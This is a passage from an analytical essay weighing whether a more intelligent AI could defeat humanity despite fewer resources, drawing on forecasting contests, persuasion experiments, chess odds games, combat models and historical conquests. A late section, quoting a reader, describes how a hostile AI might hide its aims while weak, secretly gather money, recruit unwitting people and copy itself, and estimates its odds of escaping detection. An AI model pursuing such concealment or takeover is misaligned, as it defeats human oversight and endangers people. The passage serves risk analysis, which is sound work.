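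Barak and Edelman therefore object to picturing the contest as unaided people against machines, since people will have AI engineers and advisers too. They imagine two competing firms, one with a human chief executive and AI staff and the other run entirely by AI, and expect the all-AI firm to have little or no advantage. On this view, four of Bostrom's six superpowers (hacking, technology research, economic productivity and intelligence amplification) are mostly work for the AI staff.

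Barak and Edelman argue that if fast and accurate thinking were the key to leadership, leaders would come from the top 0.1%, about three standard deviations above the mean. Their evidence is the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees averaged about 0.85 standard deviations above the mean, and members of parliament about 0.7. Doctors averaged 1.2, but the executives earned three times as much as the doctors.

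That inference is weak. Suppose test scores correlate at 0.3 with the ability to lead, and firms choose people three standard deviations above average in that ability. Those people would average 0.9 standard deviations above the mean on the test, close to the Swedish figure for large firms. The data are therefore consistent with intelligence helping leaders moderately, and we cannot infer from them what happens far outside the human range. A reader commenting on the essay also disputes the classification of jobs, since scientists may follow a research program for decades while many executives think about the next quarter.

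The limits of prediction provide a better argument for diminishing returns. In a *chaotic* system, small errors grow exponentially. If errors double every day, an initial error *e* becomes *e* × 2^*t* after *t* days, so a forecast that becomes useless once the error reaches size *E* lasts log₂(*E*/*e*) days. Making the initial measurements a thousand times more precise extends the forecast by log₂(1000) days, or about ten. Extending it by a month would require measurements about a billion times more precise than the original ones.

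In AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball*, the uncertainty in the ball's position grows about fivefold each time it hits a disk, so an error that starts at the size of an atom is as large as the disks after 12 bounces. Measuring the position a thousand times more precisely extends the prediction by just over four bounces. According to Heninger and Johnson's *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, detailed weather simulations become useless after about ten days, when historical averages for the place do better.

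Extra computing power cannot remove this limit, because some of the initial uncertainty is physical. But Heninger and Johnson concede that the overall statistics of a chaotic system are often predictable when the details are not. A forecaster who cannot say whether it will rain on a given day next July can still say that July will be warmer than January. Heninger and Johnson also acknowledge that it is hard to prove anything about chaos in messier systems, including the human brain. The doubling time in the example above is only an illustration, since nobody has measured how fast errors grow in a forecast of a war or an election.

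### Steering without long forecasts

The most common reply to the argument from chaos is that an agent acts on the world as well as observing it. Skilled pinball players catch the ball on a flipper and aim for ramps that return it to them, which keeps it away from the parts of the table where they cannot predict its path. *Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* gives the example of a double pendulum, a standard chaotic system that rapid vibration can hold upright. It also objects that the argument would count against human planning, since people carry out plans in the same unpredictable world. On this view, anyone who thinks chaos protects humanity must show that people have already found nearly all the regularities worth exploiting.

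A reader's comment on *You can't predict a game of pinball* argues that the better one can control outcomes, the less one needs accurate long-range forecasts. That is plausible for a pendulum, but in a war other people are also trying to control the outcome. A comment on Heninger and Johnson's essay observes that opponents who can react quickly may need much less intelligence to cancel a clever intervention than it took to devise it. An AI would also need continued access to events to keep influencing them.

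An AI can win despite limited foresight, because people face the same limit and it needs only to be better than its opponents. In the example where errors double every day, the side with measurements a thousand times better can see ten days further ahead. Germany attacked on May 10, 1940, and its tanks reached the Channel on May 20, so ten more days of foresight would have covered the decisive part of the campaign. Over a twenty-year plan, the same ten days would make almost no difference. The argument from chaos therefore gives much stronger support to Barak and Edelman's view of long-term strategy than to the claim that AI would have little advantage in a short war.

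The last reply is that language models train on text, which includes a vast record of wars, negotiations and campaigns. Barak and Edelman estimate that a worker reads about 2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) a year. At that rate, reading a trillion tokens of training text would take 500,000 years. (Their essay says 5 million years, which seems to be a slip.) Models can also train on events themselves. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* (2025) studies how to train language models to forecast world events through reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from the results of its attempts.

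History is still a poor substitute for a simulator in one respect. It records what followed from the decisions people made, but we can't learn from it with certainty what would have followed from the ones they rejected. Reading every account of 1940 would not show a model what would have happened if the Allies had turned around in time. In a simulated game, Ataraxos could try both choices thousands of times.

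### "Strategically superhuman" agents

A program could exceed every person at some of the skills of strategy and remain harmless because it lacks others. *Not all capabilities will be created equal* therefore proposes watching for *strategically superhuman* agents, meaning AI agents that are better than the best groups of people at real-world strategic action. It lists three components of this ability:

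- predicting the world, and especially how people and groups will behave;
- social skills, including persuasion, delegation and building coalitions;
- planning and gathering resources over years, and adjusting as circumstances change.

The essay predicts that existential risk from AI agents will arrive no sooner than agents that match people at strategy, and probably soon after them. Such an agent would not have to be good at everything, since it could pay or persuade people to do what it could not.

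The standard is success in the world, so a brilliant plan from a system that cannot carry it out would not count. This avoids the mistake of inferring power from test scores. But strategic success depends on money, access and allies as well as skill, so the definition combines the second claim in the argument with the third, that skill outweighs resources. The standard also makes the threshold harder to use as a warning, because an observer might be able to confirm that an agent had crossed it only after the agent had beaten a capable group of people at something important. According to the essay, the concept is as vague as the alternatives. Its list of components is still useful, because researchers have measured the first two.

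### Forecasting

Superforecasters are people who have consistently outperformed others in forecasting tournaments. ForecastBench, a public test, compares them with AI using the Brier score, the squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not). Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters, and projected that AI would match superforecasters in late 2026.

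AI may have matched superforecasters by July. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. One, from the company Cassi AI, scored better than the superforecasters' median forecast on questions from prediction markets, where people bet on events.

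*Not So Fast*, a rebuttal from Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions, objects that the human forecasts date from 2024. The superforecasters mostly worked alone and rarely updated their answers, although research has found that teams do better. The AI systems may also have been copying market prices, since an earlier model's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices in its instructions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026) compared ForecastBench's entrants with those prices. Of the 527 forecasters covered by August 2026, 442 did worse than the market price and none reliably beat it. Cassi's system and the superforecasters came closest.

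Metaculus, a forecasting website, runs a contest that avoids both problems. Each season, ten professional forecasters answer new questions and can discuss them with one another. According to *FutureEval Spring Results*, the site hides their answers from the competing AI systems, or bots. On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 × ln(*b*/*p*), where *b* and *p* are the probabilities that the bots and the professionals gave to what actually happened. Zero means a tie. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the scores for a team of the ten best bots:

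| Season | Bots' average score against the professionals |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.03 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 |

If every question had been yes-or-no, a score of −20.03 would mean that the bots typically gave the true outcome a probability 18% lower than the professionals did. A score of −0.26 would mean a probability about 0.3% lower, a difference far too small to distinguish from luck. Four of the ten professionals still beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring.

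In 2025, Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with an AI forecasting company, wrote that language models could not compete with the best people on social and political questions. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he says he has changed his mind. He thinks AI still has worse judgment than people, but that judgment matters less than he used to believe. An AI can do research in half an hour that would take him a week, so it can calculate what people have to guess. *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (Alexander, 2026) relays a start-up founder's statement that the company's AI turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. Even if the figure is right, one such success among many traders is weaker evidence than the Metaculus contests.

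These results undermine the strongest form of the case against transfer. In about a year, AI went from clearly worse than the best forecasters to roughly level with them, in a field with no simulator. But the questions are mostly short-term. A typical one in the spring contest asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver that quarter, and Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* makes a similar complaint about the ForecastBench questions that had resolved. No one in these contests was trying to deceive the forecasters the way Germany deceived the Allies. De Neufville adds that decision-makers can rarely decide what to do from a probability alone, since they also need to know why something is likely and what would change it.

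Reaching parity would also leave open how much further AI can improve. Bots and professionals may both be close to the limit of what anyone can predict, in which case AI will gain little more. Or AI may be passing the human level and go on to become much better, as it did in chess. *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future* notes that nobody knows where the limit is. Contests over several years could help show which is true. A large AI lead in predicting events two or three years away would be strong evidence against Barak and Edelman, who would expect a lead only on next month's events.

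### Persuasion

Barak and Edelman were skeptical that greater intelligence would help much with manipulation, and compared manipulating people to talking a dog out of a bone. AI has since beaten expert persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), people rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text and then rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, moved opinion 8.3 points further than a chat about something unrelated did. AI moved it 4.6 points further than the debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues, prepared for hours and stood to win bonuses of up to £1,000. In the first two studies, none of the 275 people who competed against AI was more persuasive than it by more than chance would explain.

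AI also raised more money than professional canvassers. In a separate experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers increased the average gift by about 7 pence, and AI increased it by about 21 pence.

AI's advantage came from volume. It sent 294 words per reply almost instantly, while debaters sent 54 words after about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited AI to human speed and length, its lead over debaters who had practiced against it fell from 4.1 points to zero. The number of factual claims predicted a conversation's effect better than the number of accurate claims did. These results count against the idea that AI has found a deep insight into human psychology, although speed would also be an advantage in a political campaign.

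Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, AI's persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new decision about giving.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion in more ordinary use. They gave 3,160 people a general-purpose chatbot, which for some of them secretly argued against their views on universal basic income (a regular government payment to everyone) whenever the subject fitted the conversation. Eight weeks of this moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while a single openly persuasive conversation moved it by 0.36. These shifts are equivalent to about 1 and 21 percentage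 points in a yes-or-no vote.

The chatbot had few opportunities to persuade. It brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to influence never saw the subject mentioned, even after the researchers added features to encourage talk about the economy. But the lack of opportunities was only part of the explanation. People whose earlier conversations suggested more openings had more than twice as many persuasive exchanges as those with the fewest, yet their views changed no more. Users also rated the secretly persuasive chatbot as more biased and were less willing to keep using it. Velez and colleagues deliberately kept the persuasion subtle and changed only the chatbot's instructions, so a company that also retrained its model might achieve more.

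AI is therefore superhuman at persuasion when a willing reader spends about a quarter of an hour on the subject. In neither experiment did a rival persuader answer the AI's arguments, as one would in an election or a war. The persuasion tasks were also small. Changing an opinion about basic income is much easier than persuading an army to surrender. Weisiger argues that no message, however well made, would make soldiers or officials act against their core interests, and that people who suspect AI propaganda may resist harder.

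There is much less evidence on the third component, planning over years. A five-year plan takes five years to test, so no one can yet have watched a model released in 2026 carry one out. Simulated businesses can shorten the test, but then the model's success depends on how the simulator models customers and competitors. Even results from a real business are ambiguous evidence of planning skill. Barak and Edelman mention Steve Jobs, whose results at Apple and at NeXT were very different, and Jack Welch, whose record people still dispute even in hindsight.

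### What success in mathematics shows

Language models can now solve important open problems in mathematics, where there are far more possible moves at each step than in chess. This is evidence that AI can go well beyond what people have already worked out. De Neufville, who had doubted that language models could produce new insights at the frontier of knowledge, cited their success on open problems as a reason to take AI forecasters seriously. AI also improved at forecasting at around the same time, which suggests that some of the underlying ability is general.

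But mathematics, like games, is well suited to training because a computer can check a formal proof step by step. A system can make huge numbers of attempts and learn which ones succeed without waiting for real-world results. The rules are also fixed, and no opponent hides anything. Barak and Edelman's theory would predict success here, because anyone can judge a proof on its own merits. A commenter on their essay raises a complication, using the example of the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem about three-dimensional shapes. Richard Hamilton outlined a possible approach long before Grigori Perelman completed the proof, and in the meantime it was far from obvious that the approach would work. Choosing a direction for years of research under that kind of doubt is more like strategy than checking a proof is.

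Forecasting lies between mathematics and war in the kind of feedback it gives, which is slow but unambiguous because a question eventually resolves one way or the other. Progress in forecasting is better evidence that skill carries over to politics than progress in mathematics is, even though the mathematical results are much more impressive.

### Best performance and reliability

In war, a system's worst decisions matter as well as its best, because a government cannot discard a failed invasion the way a mathematician can discard failed proofs until one works. Weisiger notes that current AI solves hard problems in many fields but makes unexpected, basic errors of reasoning. De Neufville finds that AI forecasters sometimes misapply probability, trust their own reasoning too much or miss connections that others would make, though he adds that human forecasters have the same problems.

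A system can catch some occasional mistakes by answering a question several times and comparing the answers. Similarly, Metaculus's own bots make five forecasts on each question and submit a combination of them. But small error rates add up over a long operation. If each step has a 97% chance of going right, a plan with 20 independent steps has only about a 54% chance of going through without an error, unless the system notices and corrects its mistakes. Repetition also doesn't help when the system makes the same mistake every time.

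An opponent would make reliability harder by looking for situations that the system misjudges, as the Go adversaries did with KataGo. People have weaknesses too, and human opponents were able to fool the Allied generals in 1940. Whether an unreliable AI would beat people depends on how quickly each side finds the other's mistakes and whether it can survive its own.

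## How far skill can make up for fewer resources

An AI system acting against humanity would start with no army, territory or power stations, so the argument depends on skill outweighing an enormous shortage of resources. Chess *odds games*, in which the stronger player starts with fewer pieces, offer one way to measure this trade-off. The handicap that makes the game even shows how much material a given gap in skill is worth.

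### What an extra piece is worth

After his first win against Stockfish without its queen, titotal, who puts his own rating at about 1100, played on and tried other handicaps.

| Missing from Stockfish | titotal's record | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Queen | one loss in 10 games | about 90% |
| Two bishops | two wins and two losses | about 50% |
| Rook | one win and one draw in roughly 50 games | about 2% |
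| Knight | lost every game he tried | 0% |

He tried to avoid gross blunders and trade pieces whenever he could. He began the queen games with 39 points against 30 by the usual count (pawn 1, knight or bishop 3, rook 5, queen 9), an advantage of 30%. Once both sides had traded their bishops and knights, he had 27 against 18, an advantage of 50%, and Stockfish had fewer pieces to set traps with. An extra rook helped much less because it sits in a corner until late in the game. By the time he could use it, Stockfish had usually won most of the material back.

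With equal pieces, titotal would need a rating about 2,450 points higher to score half the points against Stockfish, so the two missing bishops were worth roughly that much to him. Four games is a tiny sample, but even one win in four would have been a huge improvement. He concludes that there is always some imbalance that no amount of intelligence can overcome. He also accepts that people would need far more than a 30% advantage in a real war, since generals have often won when heavily outnumbered.

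A handicap is worth more to a stronger player. titotal quotes the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who estimates that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points when the weaker player is an international master, the title below grandmaster. Kaufman, rated about 2400, can give a knight to students rated 1800, which makes it worth about 600 points. A player rated 1100 can give one to a player rated 900, and among average eight-year-olds the knight is worth perhaps 50 points. Weak players often lose pieces by accident, so they soon lose the extra one. For the same reason, titotal's father could play without a queen and still beat him when titotal was a child.

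Humanity's resources would likewise help only as far as people could use them. Armies have long experience of holding ground against other armies, but almost none of hunting for copies of a program on rented computers. In that kind of contest, people might be closer in skill to the eight-year-old than to the master.

### Programs trained to play at a disadvantage

Critics of the experiment object that Stockfish is bad at odds games. It calculates on the assumption that its opponent will always find the best reply. When it is a queen down, every line therefore looks lost, and it scores a trap little better than a quiet trade. Its developers also tune it on ordinary games, where such positions rarely arise. A grandmaster who was a queen down against an amateur would complicate the game and wait for mistakes.

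In *Search-contempt*, Joshi (2025) measured how much assuming a strong opponent hurts a chess program's results. The test used Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program that uses AlphaZero's method. As the standard search learns which replies are best for the opponent, it directs more and more of its visits to them. Playing without a queen against a fixed opponent, this search won 23% of games when it examined 100 positions per move and 35% at 800, but only 25% at 20,000, because the extra search made the imagined opponent too good. Joshi's version stops updating the opponent's replies after a set number of visits, then picks them at random in the proportions reached so far. The imagined opponent therefore keeps making mistakes while Leela looks further ahead. This version won 37%, 58% and 82% of games at the same three search sizes.

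The Leela developers also retrained the network, using knight-odds games between Leela and a program that imitates strong human play (Marcogio9, 2024, *Fine-Tuning Lc0 Network for Odds Games*). *Leela vs GM Joel Benjamin* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025) compares matches against two grandmasters with almost identical ratings. David Navara easily beat the ordinary network, and nine months later Awonder Liang lost to the retrained one. Later results come from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Larry Kaufman, 2025), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (Leela Chess Zero, 2025), and *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* (Blass, 2025), a forum discussion in which Kaufman, who helps run the programs, reported the scores. In blitz, each player has only a few minutes for the whole game.

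| Opponent | Missing from Leela | Pace | Score, Leela first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navara, before retraining | Knight | Fast | 3–7 |
| Aleksandr Lenderman | Knight | 15 minutes | 15–3 |
| Liang | Knight | Fast | 9.5–4.5 |
| Fabiano Caruana, then ranked second in the world | Knight | Blitz | 8.5–0.5 |
| Joel Benjamin | Knight | 60 minutes | 3.5–4.5 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Knight | Blitz | 14–2 |
| Hikaru Nakamura | Rook | Blitz | 9.5–4.5 |
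| Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Rook | Blitz | 44.5–14.5 |
| 17 players rated from 1900 to 2463 | Rook | 90 minutes | 22–9 |

Leela's results are much stronger than those titotal got with Stockfish. By the Elo formula, his 2% score against Stockfish without a rook means that it played at about 1780. Leela without a rook performed at 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. Stockfish without two bishops played at about titotal's own level of 1100, while Leela without two knights, a slightly smaller handicap, performed at 1743. Both comparisons rest on small samples and on titotal's guess at his rating, but they suggest that preparing an engine for odds games against people added around 600 points. In blitz, a person needs to be close to an international master to score evenly against Leela even when it plays without a queen.

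His broader claim still holds, because extra material can make up for a large gap in skill. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games, an international master rated about 2400 is an even match for Leela playing without a rook, and a strong grandmaster rated about 2600 is an even match for Leela playing without a knight. The best programs are rated about 3500 or higher in ordinary chess, so one knight offsets a gap of around 900 points or more.

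Chess programs have also managed to compete under handicaps that once looked crushing. *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (Leela Chess Zero, 2026) describes games in which the Leela program gave up its queen in return for a knight. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong titled player to finish ahead over 30 consecutive blitz games. More than a dozen grandmasters and international masters tried. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose blitz rating is over 2700, succeeded, by 20 points to 14, and he had a losing record on his first day. Beating the program took more than 70 moves on average. It played for closed positions, where a huge material lead was hard to use, and opponents often failed to win endgames when they were a whole piece ahead.

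The pace of the game mattered about as much as the special training. Without a rook, Leela had a performance rating of 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz, nearly 600 points higher than in the slow games. Even in the slow games, its opponents had little room for error. In Jerusalem, every player who beat Leela from a rook up had an accuracy score of at least 97%, and some players lost with scores above 90%. An AI that could force people to react within minutes would need fewer resources than one whose opponents had time to think and switch systems off.

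Leela's skill at odds games also came from practice against its opponents. It trained against an imitation of human play, and by December 2025 the odds programs had played more than a million games online, mostly against people, which helped the developers adjust them. A war would offer no such practice, although an AI that dealt with millions of people every day would learn a lot about their mistakes. A reader of titotal's essay notes that good human players reliably beat the computer in strategy video games at the hardest settings, where it often gets large bonuses in money and troops. But those players can also replay the game until they find a weakness.

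### Winning without understanding every position

*Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)* starts with blocked positions that Stockfish wrongly rates as winning. The game is a draw if fifty moves pass without a capture or a pawn move, but Stockfish recognizes the draw only when its search gets near that limit, and Leela does no better. According to a reply under the essay, Stockfish's developers have left the fault alone because fixing it would not win enough games to justify the added complexity. The essay concludes that an AI could have gaps that any beginner would notice and still defeat people in a fight for control of the future.

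This is a good answer to anyone who takes a silly mistake by an AI as proof that it is harmless. Whether a gap in an AI's skill matters depends on how easily an opponent can create the situation that exposes it. Blocked positions are rare in ordinary chess, but Go players learned to steer KataGo into the cyclic attack whenever they liked. Odds games may be an intermediate case. In the discussion under Kaufman's report, a forum member with a Lichess rating of only 2082 described playing 14 blitz games against Leela, which started each game without a rook. By blocking the position and moving his king back and forth, he drew five games, as many as Nakamura had, and lost the other nine. In a real conflict, people might accept a draw if it meant the AI stayed contained.

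### Lanchester's square law

Military analysts have a textbook model of quality against numbers, which the English engineer Frederick Lanchester proposed in 1914. MacKay (2005), in *Lanchester combat models*, derives it from two assumptions: every unit on each side can fire at the enemy all the time, and each unit destroys enemies at a constant rate. If there are *R* red units that each destroy *r* green units per hour, and *G* green units that each destroy *g* red ones, then

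dR/dt = −gG and dG/dt = −rR

Dividing one equation by the other and integrating gives

rR² − gG² = constant

The constant never changes sign during the battle, so the side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers wins. Numbers are squared because a bigger force does more damage and spreads the enemy's fire over more targets. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs more than nine times the quality per unit to win, and a side outnumbered ten to one needs more than a hundred times.

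The law assumes that everyone fights at once, so a small, clever force can improve its chances by fighting the enemy one part at a time. In MacKay's example, red has twice as many units, but each green unit is three times as effective. Red wins a single battle, because 2² is more than 3. If green can fight red's two halves one after the other, green wins with 58% of its force left. In general, a side outnumbered *k* to one that can split the enemy into *N* equal groups and fight them in turn needs just over *k*²/*N* times the quality. A side outnumbered three to one therefore needs just over three times the quality if it can split the enemy into three groups, instead of just over nine times.

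Numbers also count less when gunners fire blindly into an area, since a larger force gives the enemy more to hit. MacKay suggests that something similar happens when a few vastly superior units face a crowd, because the few have plenty of targets while most of the crowd cannot use its weapons. At least early in the battle, the superior side then needs an advantage in quality only about as large as its disadvantage in numbers. Much of a planner's job is to arrange fights like these, so better strategy may help less by improving the soldiers than by avoiding battles in which the square law holds.

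Historical battles give the square law little support. Dupuy Institute's *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare* (2018) cites an early study that fitted American casualties on Iwo Jima reasonably well, but later studies were less favorable. *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* (Johnson, 1990) found that the law had failed most tests against historical data. *Fitting Lanchester Equations to the Battles of Kursk and Ardennes* (Lucas and Turkes, 2004) used daily records of the two Second World War battles and found that none of the basic Lanchester laws fitted well or did consistently better than the others. Dupuy Institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed…* (2016) lists nine tests, including Lucas and Turkes's, and reports that none could establish the square law. It adds that Lanchester did not think his equations applied to ground combat. *The Wiener Path Integral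 Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) still describes the model's match with documented battles as unsatisfactory.

MacKay expected this, because battles with good records tend to be a series of small engagements instead of one large melee. Tactics seem to explain some of the mismatch. In a study of Korean War battles that the Dupuy Institute mentions, analysts made the simulated units follow the tactics of the real ones, and the simulated casualty figures came within 1% to 13% of the actual figures.

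Some researchers estimate the exponent from battle data instead of fixing it at 2. One analysis of many battles, cited by MacKay, implies an exponent of about 0.7. At that value, a side outnumbered three to one needs only 3^0.7, or about 2.2, times its opponent's quality. But the best-fitting exponent varies so much from battle to battle that MacKay considers such models of little use for predicting any particular one. The "nine times" figure therefore comes from one idealized kind of fighting, and nobody has a reliable figure for war in general. These basic equations also leave out reinforcements. Humanity could replace its losses for years, while a small force that won its first battles might have no forces left for the next.

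### The conquistadors as precedents

Small forces have sometimes taken over far larger societies. In *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as Precedents for Takeover* (2020), Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, discusses three cases from the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with about 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital fell two years later. Francisco Pizarro had 168 men when he captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa in 1532. Afonso de Albuquerque, with a few ships and at most a few thousand men, seized ports that let Portugal dominate much of the Indian Ocean trade.

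Kokotajlo points out that these men controlled a tiny share of the world's resources, knew little about the places they invaded, and often quarreled with one another. In his view, their technology and cunning were better than their opponents', but not enormously better. If that was enough, an AI with a moderate advantage might also succeed with far fewer resources than its opponents.

Matthew Restall argues in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest* (2003) that the image of a handful of Spaniards defeating an empire leaves out most of the people who fought. Tens of thousands of warriors from Tlaxcala and other cities hostile to the Aztecs besieged the capital alongside Cortés. Smallpox had already spread through the city and killed its new ruler. In Peru, an epidemic had probably killed the previous emperor, and Atahualpa had only just won a civil war against his brother when Pizarro arrived.

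Disease does not explain Afonso's success, since the Portuguese brought no comparable epidemic to Asia. He did have local help, notably at Goa, and heavy naval guns. He also targeted ports he could hold from the sea and left the great inland states alone.

Cortés's five hundred men needed local allies to defeat the Aztec empire, so the case is poor evidence that skill alone beats numbers. But Cortés did arrive with very little and acquire an army by exploiting local divisions, and an AI that could recruit people might do the same. Its allies would have aims of their own, though, and could change sides. An AI would also lack the accidental help that Cortés got from smallpox.

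Three famous successes are also weak evidence of how often such attempts work. Pánfilo de Narváez marched into Florida in 1528 with about 300 men, and only four survived. The successful expeditions could get reinforcements from overseas territories that their victims could not reach, whereas an AI's supplies would come from the society it was fighting.

### Before any conflict begins

In the chess analogy, the pieces are already on the board and both players know they are playing. titotal thinks people would have an overwhelming advantage if they discovered a hostile AI early, while it still relied on them for electricity and servers. He writes that it is hard to "outthink a missile headed for your server farm." He adds that people might beat a very intelligent AI with the help of a less intelligent one that they controlled. This would be like giving the amateur advice from a decent chess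 program as well as the extra queen.

One reader replies to the condition about early discovery that detecting deceit is itself a contest of intelligence, and that an AI able to plan at all would not reveal its hostility when it was weakest. It could behave well and wait while it earned money, recruited people who did not know what they were working for, and copied itself onto other computers. A chess player who starts without a queen has no such way to make up the loss before the first move. The AI's owners might also give it most of what it needed because it was useful. Another reader counts the knowledge in the AI's training data as a resource that it has from the start.

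In theory, growth of this kind can be fast. An AI that began with a millionth of its rivals' resources would need 20 doublings to match them. Each doubling would also give people a chance to notice. If they had a 10% chance of catching it each time, it would get through all 20 undetected only 12% of the time, but with a 2% chance per doubling it would do so 67% of the time. These figures are illustrative and treat the chances as independent, but an AI that fooled its watchers early on would probably be good at fooling them later, although a larger operation is also harder to hide. Someone would also have to act on the discovery, and a company might hesitate to shut down its most profitable system on ambiguous evidence. Unlike a chess player, who decides alone, governments and companies would have to agree on what they were facing.

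titotal himself grants that secret information, betrayal and the wider range of possible strategies in the real world all favor the more intelligent side. The game results give only partial support for this. A wider range of strategies does leave more room for skill, but hidden information seems to narrow the best programs' margins over people. People can keep secrets too. An AI planning a takeover would not know which of its apparent opportunities were tests, or who was reading its messages.

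Chess pieces also need no upkeep, so a player without a queen does not depend on the opponent to keep the other pieces working. By contrast, an AI would depend on people for electricity, new chips and repairs, at least at first, so its opponents could harm it just by stopping work. Until it had replaced those people, a war that wrecked the economy would also wreck the AI's supplies.

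## From better designs to working weapons

Better weapons could make up for a shortage of soldiers or money, but a design has no military effect until someone builds it and gets it to work. A weapons program starts with an idea and a design. Engineers then test prototypes, factories produce the weapon in quantity, and troops learn to use it. Once it reaches the battlefield, the enemy adapts, and the designers may have to revise it. AI could in principle speed up every stage, but so far it has helped most with ideas and design.

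Designing a weapon can be a small part of the effort to build it. The United States spent about $1.9 billion on the project that produced the first atomic bombs. According to Stephen Schwartz's *Atomic Audit* (1998), about 4% of that went to the Los Alamos laboratory, where scientists designed the bombs, while more than 80% went to the plants that made the nuclear material.

The time it takes to develop a weapon can divide in a similar way. Lockheed Martin won the contract for the F-35 fighter in October 2001, the first aircraft flew in December 2006, and the US Marine Corps declared its first squadron ready for combat in July 2015. Producing the initial design instantly would have saved at most about five of those roughly fourteen years, although a better design might also have avoided some of the faults found later in testing.

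### How much faster the whole program runs

Amdahl's law, which grew out of a 1967 argument by the computer engineer Gene Amdahl about the limits of parallel computing, turns this into a formula. If the work that takes up a share *p* of a program becomes *s* times faster and everything else stays the same, the whole program speeds up by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

Suppose design takes three years of a ten-year program. If AI makes design ten times faster, the program takes 7.3 years. Even if design took no time at all, the program would still take seven years, so faster design alone can make it at most about 1.4 times as fast.

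| Share of the program that AI speeds up | Speed of the whole if that share runs 10 times faster | Speed of the whole if that share takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.4 times | 1.4 times |
| 60% | 2.2 times | 2.5 times |
| 90% | 5.3 times | 10 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 20 times |

Amdahl's law may be too strict, because an organization can spend the money it saves on the slow stages. *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) models a laboratory that does this with a fixed budget. Suppose machines and people start out equally cost-effective, and AI then makes a share γ of the tasks almost free. Progress then speeds up by at most 1/(1 − γ)^*k*, where *k* depends on how badly a shortage of one kind of work holds up the rest. With the tightest bottlenecks, *k* is 1, which gives Amdahl's law again. If the bottlenecks are looser, *k* might be 2, and automating 30%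 of the tasks would then roughly double the rate of progress.

The gains from smarter AI still shrink as the AI improves. With *k* at 2 and 30% of tasks automated, making the AI 10% better at first raises the rate of progress by about 3%. Once the AI is a hundred times more cost-effective than people at those tasks, another 10% improvement adds only 0.4%. More money can pay for more tests at the same time, but it can't shorten a test that has to run for a year.

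Surveys of scientists suggest where the bottlenecks are now. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026) found that scientists save nearly seven hours a week by using AI, which would let them do a 45-hour week's work about 1.2 times as fast. *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* (Hall, 2026) reports that about 44% of the 637 scientists surveyed said their main bottleneck had moved to later stages over the past two years, and 41% had a growing backlog of untested hypotheses. Among those who saved time, 46% spent more than a quarter of it checking the AI's output.

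Amdahl's law would predict this pattern, but the evidence for it comes from scientists' recollections of their own work. Codreanu and colleagues recruited these scientists through online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI. The bottleneck also varies by field. In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu points out that researchers in computational fields can test an idea on a computer, while those in physical fields have to run an experiment to check a model's prediction. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) also treats validation as the new bottleneck.

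*How scientists use Claude* (2026), a study by Anthropic, analyzed 207,000 research sessions, and an accompanying economic model estimated how much further AI could raise scientific output. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic estimates AI could multiply scientific output by up to 16 times* (2026), if everyone adopted current AI, output would rise by a factor of 1.41 in chemistry and about 2 in computing and statistics. If AI did all the non-physical work, output would rise by a factor of 15 to 16 in computational fields but only three to four in fields such as biology and chemistry, where physical work takes up about 40% of researchers' time. Amdahl's law would limit the increase in those fields to a factor of 2.5. The model's estimate is probably higher because laboratories in the model can spend their savings on more experiments.

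Even tripling the pace of research would matter a great deal in an arms race. A country that sustained that pace for ten years while its rivals continued at the old one would do thirty years' worth of research. But this is still far slower than completing a century of weapons development in a weekend, which would require AI to take over the testing and building too.

### Fighter jets

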